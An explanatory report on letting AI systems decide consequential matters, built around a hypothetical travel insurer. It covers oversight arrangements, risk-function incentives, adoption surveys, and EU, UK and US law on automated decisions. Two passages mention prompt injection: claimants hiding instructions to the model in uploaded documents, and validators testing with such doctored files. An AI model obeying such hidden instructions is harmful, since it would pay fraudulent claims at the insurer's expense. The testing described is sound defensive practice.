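# Delegating consequential decisions to autonomous AI systems in risk-averse organisations

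## What does it mean to let an AI system decide?

An organisation delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system's output take effect without anyone in the organisation reviewing and approving that particular case. The system might make a payment, reject a loan application or stop a benefit. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies have delegated decisions to simpler software in this way for decades. Language models have widened the range of decisions that can be delegated, because they can read a doctor's letter or a complaint and reason about it. An organisation's risk, compliance and legal departments normally have to agree before it delegates such decisions, and they are often hard to persuade.

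A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's money, health, work, rights or access to a service, or that exposes the organisation to serious loss. An autonomous decision is one that takes effect without a person approving that particular case. A decision can be autonomous without being consequential, like most of those a spam filter makes, and a surgeon who reads an AI system's report and then chooses to operate makes a consequential decision that is not autonomous. Even simple software can make autonomous decisions, such as a three-line program that refuses a refund without a person's approval.

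A hypothetical insurer receives 40,000 travel claims a year, each under €1,000, for cancelled flights, lost bags and doctors' bills abroad. It is considering letting a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers) pay or refuse them. The claims come to about 160 per working day and total less than €40 million a year. No single claim could hurt the insurer much, but these decisions are consequential because a wrongly refused €900 can hurt a claimant. A mistake that the model repeats across a whole class of claims could hurt the insurer too. Wrong payments cost the insurer money, while a wrong refusal costs the claimant and won't show up as a mistake in the insurer's figures if the claimant gives up without complaining.

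### Four arrangements

The insurer could divide the work between model and staff in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to a €300 claim for a lost bag | Autonomous decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | The model summarises the file and points out a missing receipt. A claims handler decides. | No |
| A person approves each case ("human in the loop") | The model proposes paying €300. Nothing happens until a handler confirms. | No |
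| A person monitors ("human on the loop") | The model pays. A supervisor checks periodically, or receives alerts, and can step in. | Yes |
| The system acts within set limits | The model pays because the claim falls inside limits that managers fixed beforehand. Anything outside them goes to a handler. | Yes |

Both quoted terms appear in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The report gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example of a task that might suit a human in the loop, because accuracy may matter more than speed. The insurer's compliance officer could fairly cite that example, although the report is not binding and a claim for a lost suitcase is less serious than one for cancer treatment. For highly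 autonomous systems, the Board also describes a "human-in-command", who decides how much the system may do and sets its guardrails. This role is close to the last row of the table. The Board also lists a kill switch and a route of appeal to a human, and an organisation can add either to any of the four arrangements.

The rows overlap. A handler who receives only advice has to form a view, but can confirm a finished proposal without one. With 160 proposals a day and a model that is usually right, approval may become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Organisations often combine monitoring with limits, which differ in when people exercise judgement. A monitor does so while the system runs, whereas the people who set limits have done most of it before the first case arrives. An organisation can also mix arrangements within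 one process. The insurer might let the model pay small claims on its own but require a handler to approve every refusal.

It also matters what the person approves. One of the Financial Stability Board's case studies concerns a large bank with an AI system that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live, and the Board describes this as human-in-the-loop oversight. That description fits the rules, but the bank processes millions of payments a day, so its analysts cannot approve each payment that a rule intercepts. Those decisions are autonomous. A committee told that a human approves everything should ask whether that means the rules, the individual decisions, or both.

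### Rules, scores, language models and agents

The simplest automated decisions follow fixed rules. A rule such as "Pay if the policy was in force, the receipt is attached and the amount is under €200" always gives the same answer for the same claim, and anyone can see why. It goes wrong mainly on cases its author did not foresee.

Statistical scoring models, which lenders have used for decades, learn from past outcomes. A typical credit model takes a fixed list of fields, such as income and missed payments, and estimates the probability p that the borrower will default. People choose the cut-off above which the software refuses a loan. Suppose a lender earns €50 on a loan that is repaid and loses €950 on one that is not. It breaks even where (1 − p) × 50 = p × 950, which gives p = 5%, so it can set the cut-off there. Months later the lender learns which borrowers defaulted and can compare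 the predictions with what happened. It never learns how the people it refused would have behaved, which is a known weakness of the method. Automated fraud blocking works in much the same way, but feedback is quicker because customers complain when a genuine payment fails.

A language model takes in the claimant's account, the policy wording and the insurer's instructions, rather than a fixed list of fields, and generates an answer as text. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first. These can be persuasive because they read like a good handler's notes, but they do not prove how the model reached its answer. An AI agent is a system, built on a model, that chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. At the insurer, an agent might look up the flight, write to the airline and issue the payment. The Financial Stability Board warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate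 steps and go wrong at any of them, so a tester has to judge whether its actions were appropriate as well as whether it reached the goal.

An insurer with twenty years of automated fraud scoring has already faced some of the problems of letting an AI system decide. Even opacity is not new, since some banks already use neural networks to approve or decline credit card applications. The habits of setting thresholds in advance, watching for drift and letting customers appeal transfer well, but other parts of the experience transfer badly.

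The Board notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change a language model's output. In a claims process, the claimant supplies much of that wording, and a dishonest claimant can hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document, an attack known as prompt injection. A fraudster can also game a scoring model, but only by changing the values entered in its fields.

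The standard for judging decisions is also weaker. A lender can check a loan decision against whether the borrower defaults, but no later event may ever settle whether an insurer should have refused a claim under an ambiguous exclusion clause. As the Board acknowledges, there is sometimes no verified correct answer against which to test a generative system, and firms may need subject experts to judge its output.

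Validation is the formal check that a model is fit for its purpose. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said their traditional approach to validation relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, so it could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

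Finally, the model may change while the organisation is using it. A bank that builds its own scorecard decides when to replace it. Firms that rent a language model may have little control over updates, which suppliers often introduce at short notice, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of UK regulators and industry members. After an update, earlier test results may no longer apply to the model in use.

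### Who has to agree, and why they tend to refuse

Large financial firms usually divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, which at the insurer is the claims department. It proposes the system, owns the results and operates the daily controls. The second line, which includes the risk and compliance teams, challenges the first. The risk team assesses how likely a loss is, how large it could be, and whether the risk fits the company's risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amount of risk that the board has said it will accept. A board can also use its risk appetite statement to ban some uses of AI altogether, and the Financial Stability Board gives the example of fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. The compliance team checks whether the system would meet regulators' rules and the company's own policies.

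Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two have done what they claim. It normally stays out of the decision to approve, because it would otherwise have to audit its own choice. Lawyers advise on whether the law permits the decision, what the contract with the supplier says and how a court might view a refusal. In many companies they sit outside the three lines. Hospitals and public bodies use other titles, but many also separate those who run a service from those who check it.

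The Financial Stability Board considers it essential to keep testing, risk management and audit separate from the development team. The same idea underlies independent validation, which is testing by people who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval.

These functions have a reason to lean towards refusal whatever the merits of a proposal. If the insurer's model would bring a gain G when it works, and has a probability p of a failure costing L, the company benefits on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. The risk officer who signs the approval receives some credit c if the model works and some blame b if it fails, so she benefits on average from approving only if (1 − p) × c is greater than p × b. Her credit may be small, because newspapers write about the family whose claim a machine wrongly refused rather than the 30,000 travellers who got their money a week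 sooner. If c is close to zero, refusing is safer for her at almost any p, including many values at which the company would gain. If she refuses, no one sees how the system would have performed, so there is no evidence that refusing was a mistake.

This is an argument from incentives and not a documented finding, and the published evidence supports it only in part. Second-line caution is real: the Bank of England's roundtable summary says that it may delay deployment. The causes it suggests are a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. The second of these is at least compatible with fear of blame, since a complete file is also a defence. Citi Institute's *Agentic AI and the Future of Risk Decision-Making* (2026) points to another piece of the mechanism. After a loss, it is often unclear whether the original risk assessment was flawed or events overwhelmed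 a sound one. An officer who expects others to judge her by the outcome has good reason to avoid outcomes. (The same article concludes that AI in risk management should be "a decision-support tool, rather than a decision-maker".)

It is hard to get credit for gains from an AI system when nobody can measure them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 55% of industry respondents had difficulty measuring the value of their AI systems, rising to 76% among large financial institutions.

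The refusals may still be correct. The first line has the opposite bias, because the claims department gets the credit for faster settlement, and the three lines exist partly to counter one bias with the other. The roundtable participants disagreed about whether the current level of caution was optimal.

### How much autonomy is in use

The most informative recent figures for financial firms come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results. Of 196 responding firms, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 80% of those had deployed AI agents. The same share used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions,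 and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could evidently report more than one kind.

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, but some of the 46% probably also let agents take autonomous decisions, because an agent that executes an action within predefined rules may well do so without anyone approving the case. Many of those actions may be trivial, such as routing an email. The survey's question about sensitive activities is a better guide to consequential decisions. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The invented insurer's plan would belong in that group. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

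Large trading houses appear to be equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times. This presumably refers to newer kinds of AI, since algorithmic trading is long established.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they measure something else. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of its industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% scaling it or transforming their business with it. These are stages of adoption, so a firm can be scaling an agent that only drafts memos. The sample also leans towards newer companies, with 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, and more of the fintechs were adopting agentic AI (57% against 45%).

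EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41% of the 1,754 senior leaders surveyed in business and government said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% said they let agents initiate financial transactions. According to CIO Dive, a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and that 93% of those, or roughly 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy.

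The gap between 2% and 58% is too large to be a real difference in behaviour. "Autonomy" can mean choosing the order in which to search three databases or moving a customer's money, and a person may still review a decision that an agent "approves". The respondents also differ. The EY sample spans many industries, while the British firms were answering their own regulators, which may have led them to understate their agents' autonomy. For regulated finance, the UK survey deserves the most weight because it separates levels of autonomy and covers particular activities. On that evidence, agents are common but still rarely make consequential decisions alone.

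These figures all count organisations. None gives the share of decisions that take effect without human approval, which a board would most like to know and which could differ widely from the share of organisations. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. A big bank counts as one firm in these figures, even though an agent it uses to settle disputed card payments could make more autonomous decisions in a week than a hundred smaller firms make in a year.

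## Which decisions does the law allow a machine to take alone?

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States bans autonomous decisions, but legislators have attached conditions to those that seriously affect people. These conditions are often stricter for refusals than for approvals. The travel insurer can pay most claims automatically with little legal difficulty, but automatic refusals are harder to justify and, for some claims, would be unlawful without further steps.

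### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so an organisation that takes such a decision outside the permitted exceptions breaks the law even if nobody objects.

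A decision is not "solely automated" if a person takes a real part in it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. If the person's approval is only a token, the decision is still solely automated in law. If one handler had to approve all 160 of the insurer's daily claims in an eight-hour shift, she would have three minutes for each, and a court might doubt that she had weighed the documents herself.

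When drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud demanded an explanation, Uber answered that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic. The appeal rulings made Uber and its rival Ola disclose information about their automated decisions, as Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that its reviewers play a real role, with records of what they looked at and when they disagreed with the system.

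The GDPR sets no monetary threshold for a "similarly significant" effect. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under the 2018 guidelines, the relevant factors are whether a decision substantially changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and how vulnerable the person is. Refusing a claim for a €900 hospital bill would probably qualify, while refusing €15 for toiletries after a bag arrived late probably would not. But the insurer doesn't know how much any given sum matters to a claimant, so a cautious lawyer would treat refusals in general as covered.

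The article has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision with significant effects if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception is hard for the insurer to rely on because regulators read "necessary" narrowly. Automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work, and the insurer's own staff already settle these claims by hand. The insurer could argue that the volume makes human handling impractical, which the guidelines accept in some circumstances, but that argument is weak at 160 claims a day. Consent is also hard to rely on because it must be freely given. A claimant who must accept automation to get her money has not freely consented, so the insurer would have to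 offer a human-handled route that was not noticeably worse.

An organisation that uses the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people in advance that it makes the decision automatically. An organisation may base a solely automated decision within Article 22 on health data only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction affects the insurer because a claim for a doctor's bill nearly always contains a diagnosis.

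### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to stay outside Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person take the decision. Many had assumed that this arrangement was enough. In the case, C-634/21, the German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a woman a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it gave her the figure and a general outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

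The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

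Suppose the travel insurer buys fraud scores from a supplier, and its handlers refuse nearly every claim that scores above 80. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the supplier may be making an automated decision and may need its own exception, even if handlers sign the refusals. Counsel would want to know how often handlers depart from the score, but a low rate could mean either that they defer to it or that it is usually right.

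The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. It is less clear whether the ruling applies in the same way to a model and a handler inside one insurer, but the test of real human involvement gives much the same result. If the handler's decision follows automatically from the model's output, arguing that she made the decision does little to help the insurer.

### The explanation that a person can demand

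The GDPR also gives people subject to these decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case concerned a woman who wanted to know why an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit insufficient, after an Austrian mobile phone operator relied on it to refuse her a contract costing €10 a month.

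The Court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. If a company believes that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure.

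A lender with a conventional scorecard can meet this standard fairly easily, for instance by calculating that €200 more in monthly income would have led to approval. Meeting it with a reasoning model is harder, because the Court asked for the principles *actually* applied, and the model's written steps do not prove which principles it applied. The insurer could rerun a refused claim with one fact changed, such as adding the missing receipt, and tell the claimant whether the result changes. This is useful only if the model gives the same answer whenever it reruns the unchanged claim. The insurer could avoid much of the difficulty by using the model to extract the facts from the documents and fixed rules to decide the claim. It could then tell the claimant which rule it applied and to which facts, and she could dispute either.

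### Has EU reform changed Article 22?

Article 22 itself has not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission wanted to recast the article as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and to make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Turki reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found that the wider package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

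The member states have since pulled back from the first of these changes. By March 2026, an early draft from the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its removal. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), written in April by the presidency leading the talks, confirmed that the compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions.

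The second change survived in a softer form, as a recital (an explanatory paragraph in a law's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them as an article does). Under recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, an organisation may still decide automatically even if a human could take the same decision, but it should use the least intrusive automated method where several would work equally well. If that wording becomes law, the insurer's strongest legal obstacle to automatic refusals would shrink considerably, because its staff's ability to handle the claims would no longer count against it. The safeguards and the limits on health data would still apply.

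The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, does not list Article 22 among the main changes. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Counsel advising the insurer in late 2026 therefore has to work with the old text and the narrow reading of "necessary".

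### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. For most solely automated decisions, a British organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests. As safeguards, it must also inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British insurer can therefore automate its decision on a lost suitcase without having to argue that automation is necessary.

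The old restriction still applies to health data and other sensitive categories. A British insurer can satisfy it by obtaining explicit consent, or by combining contractual necessity with a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 that permits some uses of health data for insurance purposes, including administering claims.

Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has advised in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to override the system. The regulator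 has been revising its guidance for the new Act, so counsel should check the current version. The test is close to the EU's, but the consequences of failing it are lighter in Britain, where most solely automated decisions are allowed with safeguards.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR applies to any solely automated decision with serious effects, however simple the software. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended use and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, judging creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and selecting or dismissing workers. The high-risk class also includes, under Annex I, AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

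Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed. They must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. A hospital or bank in that position must, among other things:

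- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it,
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative,
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents,
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and
- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to take decisions about them or to help take them.

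Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act requires a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match. A lender could satisfy both articles by having a person monitor its system and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, because that person does not take part in each refusal. Sending every refusal to a credit officer may take the lender outside Article 22, but the AI Act's duties still apply.

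These duties were to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amendments came into force in July. Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027 and Annex I product duties on 2 August 2028, as set out in the compromise covered by Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the legislators also set fixed dates for the duty to inform people under Article 26(11).

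A legal briefing published by EACCNY, the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York, describes the Act's risk-based structure as intact despite the postponement. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises companies to keep planning for the deadlines. A large bank may need most of the extra time to work out which of its systems qualify.

The insurer's system probably does not fall under Annex III of the EU AI Act. The annex covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, whereas this system settles travel insurance claims. If the company later used the system's findings to price health cover, it would have to reassess whether the annex applies.

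### The United States: reasons, opt-outs and clinicians

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Its rules differ by sector and state, and tend to require reasons or a human decision-maker for certain kinds of refusal.

The longest-standing rule covers credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The lender may automate the refusal entirely, but it may not use a model whose reasons it cannot identify.

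California's privacy regulator has gone further, with regulations on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to give notice before using it, explain on request how they used it, and in many cases let people opt out. One exception to the opt-out is when the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The final list leaves out insurance, so it would not cover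 the refusal of a travel claim.

In September 2026 California also banned employers from firing workers based on AI alone. State laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass unless the text gives another date, so employers should plan for 1 January 2027 and have counsel confirm the date.

The legal distinction between approving and refusing is clearest in health insurance. Since 1 January 2025, California has barred health plans and insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision. Texas has banned the use of automated systems to make adverse determinations in medical necessity reviews since September 2025. Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the federal programme for older Americans, must have a physician or other appropriate health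 professional review a denial on medical grounds before issuing it. These rules leave plans considerable room to automate approvals, evidently because legislators thought wrongly paying for care was less dangerous than wrongly withholding it.

A state's position can change quickly, as Colorado's has. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, due to start in February 2026 and later postponed to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law centres on telling people about automated decision-making, explaining adverse outcomes, and letting people correct their data and obtain human review. The federal government has also opposed some state AI laws, so a company with customers in Colorado should confirm the start date again before relying on it.

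| Rule | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 25 May 2018; reform still under negotiation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, the same articles, for Annex I products | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | In force |
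| California, automated decision-making regulations | In force; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| California, ban on AI-only firing | Passed in September 2026; default start 1 January 2027 |
| California, AI-only denial of health cover | Ban in force since 1 January 2025 |
| Colorado, replacement AI law | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### Paying a claim and refusing one

German law applies the distinction between paying and refusing directly to insurers. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act relies on Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows exceptions in national law. An insurer may decide a claim solely by automated means if it grants what the person asked for, even if the decision rests on health data. It may also refuse automatically where it applies binding fee scales for medical treatment, provided that the claimant can obtain human intervention and contest the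 result. A foreign doctor's bill will rarely fall under such a scale. Other automated refusals need the contract or consent exception in the GDPR itself.

In a member state without such a law, the insurer could plausibly argue that paying a claim in full does not significantly affect anyone in the sense of Article 22, since a claimant who has received everything she asked for has nothing to contest. The argument could fail, because Article 22 also covers "legal effects" without requiring them to be harmful, and a payment discharges a contractual debt. The German legislature presumably thought that insurers needed its permission. The practical risk is still small, because claimants who are paid in full rarely complain.

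| Claim and outcome | GDPR without a special national law | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost bag, paid in full | Low risk | Expressly allowed | Allowed with safeguards |
| Lost bag, refused | Needs the contract or consent exception, and safeguards | Same as under the GDPR | Allowed with safeguards |
| Doctor's bill, paid in full | Low risk of complaint; on a cautious reading, needs explicit consent | Expressly allowed | Needs explicit consent or the insurance condition |
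| Doctor's bill, refused | Needs explicit consent, and safeguards | Same, unless a binding fee scale applies | Needs explicit consent or the insurance condition, and safeguards |

The easiest arrangement to defend would let the model pay claims in full and send everything else to a handler. Partial payments count as refusals, because paying €300 on a €500 claim means refusing €200. If the model marks a referred claim "refuse" and the handler nearly always agrees, the insurer faces the same problem as in SCHUFA. A safer design would give the handler the documents and a list of open questions without a recommendation, though each review would take longer.

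The insurer also can't assume that health data will appear only in medical claims. A traveller may explain that her suitcase disappeared while she was in hospital with a broken hip, and a language model assessing the claim will read that too. The insurer could have another tool remove such details before the model decides, or treat any claim that mentions illness or injury as a medical one.

### What legal counsel can and cannot clear

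Counsel can tell the insurer which laws apply, whether each type of decision has a legal basis, and what notices and appeal routes it must provide. She can oversee the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before an organisation uses systematic automated evaluation of people to make decisions that significantly affect them. She can check that the supplier's contract gives the insurer enough information to answer a claimant or a regulator. She can probably approve, with few reservations, the automatic payment in full of claims without health data.

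Counsel would have to give a more qualified answer about automatic refusals. In much of the EU, the contract exception is open to challenge, though the pending reform may strengthen it. She can estimate how a regulator or court would react, but she can't be certain. Fines for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A board with little appetite for legal risk may reasonably decide against automating refusals when most of the time saved comes from automating payments.

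She needs some information that legal analysis can't provide. She can require handlers to exercise real judgement, but only observation will show whether they do, and only testing will show whether the explanations match how the model behaves. The law sets no general error rate below which a wrong refusal is acceptable, and a lawful basis for deciding automatically does not automatically protect the insurer from liability when a particular decision is wrong. If counsel's approval depends on assumptions about any of these, she should write those assumptions into the approval and name the person who has to check them.

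## What do risk, compliance and legal functions ask for before they approve?

Before they approve a proposal to automate decisions, risk, compliance and legal functions ask for a written description of what the system may do, a rating of the harm it could cause, tests by people who did not build it, and a named person who is accountable for the results. They rarely need to give a plain yes or no, and may approve something smaller than the business requested. Large banks have used a procedure like this for statistical models for years. Hospitals and public bodies often assemble theirs from clinical safety, procurement and data protection reviews, but the questions are much the same.

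### One proposal, from inventory to expiry date

Suppose the head of claims at the travel insurer proposes letting a reasoning model rented from a supplier pay or refuse all 40,000 claims a year. She first enters the proposal in the inventory, a register of every AI system the company uses or plans to use. The Financial Stability Board suggests that an entry include approved and prohibited uses, data sources, known limitations, dependence on suppliers and who is accountable. Banks that deploy agents also record which tools each agent can access. Some large banks keep the inventory in dedicated software, and some that use less AI keep it in a spreadsheet.

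The law firm Polsinelli advises banks to include AI features that suppliers have built into products the bank already uses, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI*. It also recommends writing down which actions each tool can take alone and which need a person's approval. The insurer therefore has to replace "AI-assisted claims handling" with "issues payments of up to €1,000 and sends refusals without approval", because reviewers can't rate or test a system without knowing what it is allowed to do.

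The risk team then rates the proposal. The Financial Stability Board separates materiality from risk, though firms may assess both in one process. Materiality is the system's importance to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet key legal obligations, including those to customers. A travel business with less than €40 million in claims may be minor for a large insurer, but the risk to individual claimants is still considerable.

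In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, gave bank examiners an illustrative four-tier method for rating AI systems. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4 covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's own examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. The scale doesn't apply to travel insurers, but by analogy the insurer's proposal would probably fall in Tier 1, and the same model preparing files for a handler would rate lower because it would have less autonomy.

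The €1,000 cap on each claim can mislead the people doing the rating. The number of claims that could go wrong before anyone notices matters more. This is roughly the daily volume, times the days to detection, times the share of claims affected. At 160 claims a day, if the model misreads an exclusion clause that matters in 5% of claims and staff take 20 working days to notice, 160 people will have received a wrong answer (160 × 20 × 0.05). Detection within five days would cut that to 40. A good risk officer will therefore ask how the insurer would find out about a mistake, as well as how often the model makes one.

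Reviewers will then ask why something simpler than the chosen model won't do. The Financial Stability Board would have firms choose a more explainable type of AI where appropriate and feasible, or else consider controls that compensate for the lack of explanation. If a policy pays a fixed €100 for any flight more than four hours late, a rule and a flight database can settle the claim. The head of claims has a stronger case for a reasoning model when the evidence is a letter from a Greek clinic.

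The data checks cover the claims files used in testing and the customer information that the live system will handle. Past decisions include handlers' mistakes, so a test that uses them as the answer key marks a model correct for repeating those mistakes. Someone has to re-examine a sample of the decisions before testing, starting with refusals that the company later reversed. For the live system, PYMNTS reports that Polsinelli advises checking how a tool processes and keeps customer information, whether it could reproduce that information in its output, and whether the contract limits the supplier's use of it for training.

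Independent validation is usually the hardest step, because the validator of a rented language model has to rely mostly on testing. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC encourages tests that account for invented facts, hostile inputs and different responses to similar prompts. The insurer's validator would want files that the project team had never used. She would also want some doctored files, such as a forged receipt, an invoice with hidden instructions to the model, and a copy of another claim rewritten in poor English. She needs more files to establish a lower error rate.

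Legal counsel will probably split the proposal into payments and refusals, and other people then have to check that her assumptions hold. For example, if her approval depends on claimants receiving an accurate reason, the validator has to test the reasons as well as the results.

The proposal then goes to a committee, which might include claims, risk, compliance, legal, data protection and security staff. The committee can approve the system in stages, beginning with supervised experiments and a pilot, an approach the Financial Stability Board also describes. The insurer's committee might have the model record a decision on every claim for three months while handlers make the real decisions. After that, the model could pay claims under €200 that contain no health data, and later claims up to €1,000. Only handlers could refuse claims. The committee should write down in advance what evidence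 it would need to move the system to the next stage. Otherwise a pilot can continue for years or expand into full use without anyone deciding that it should.

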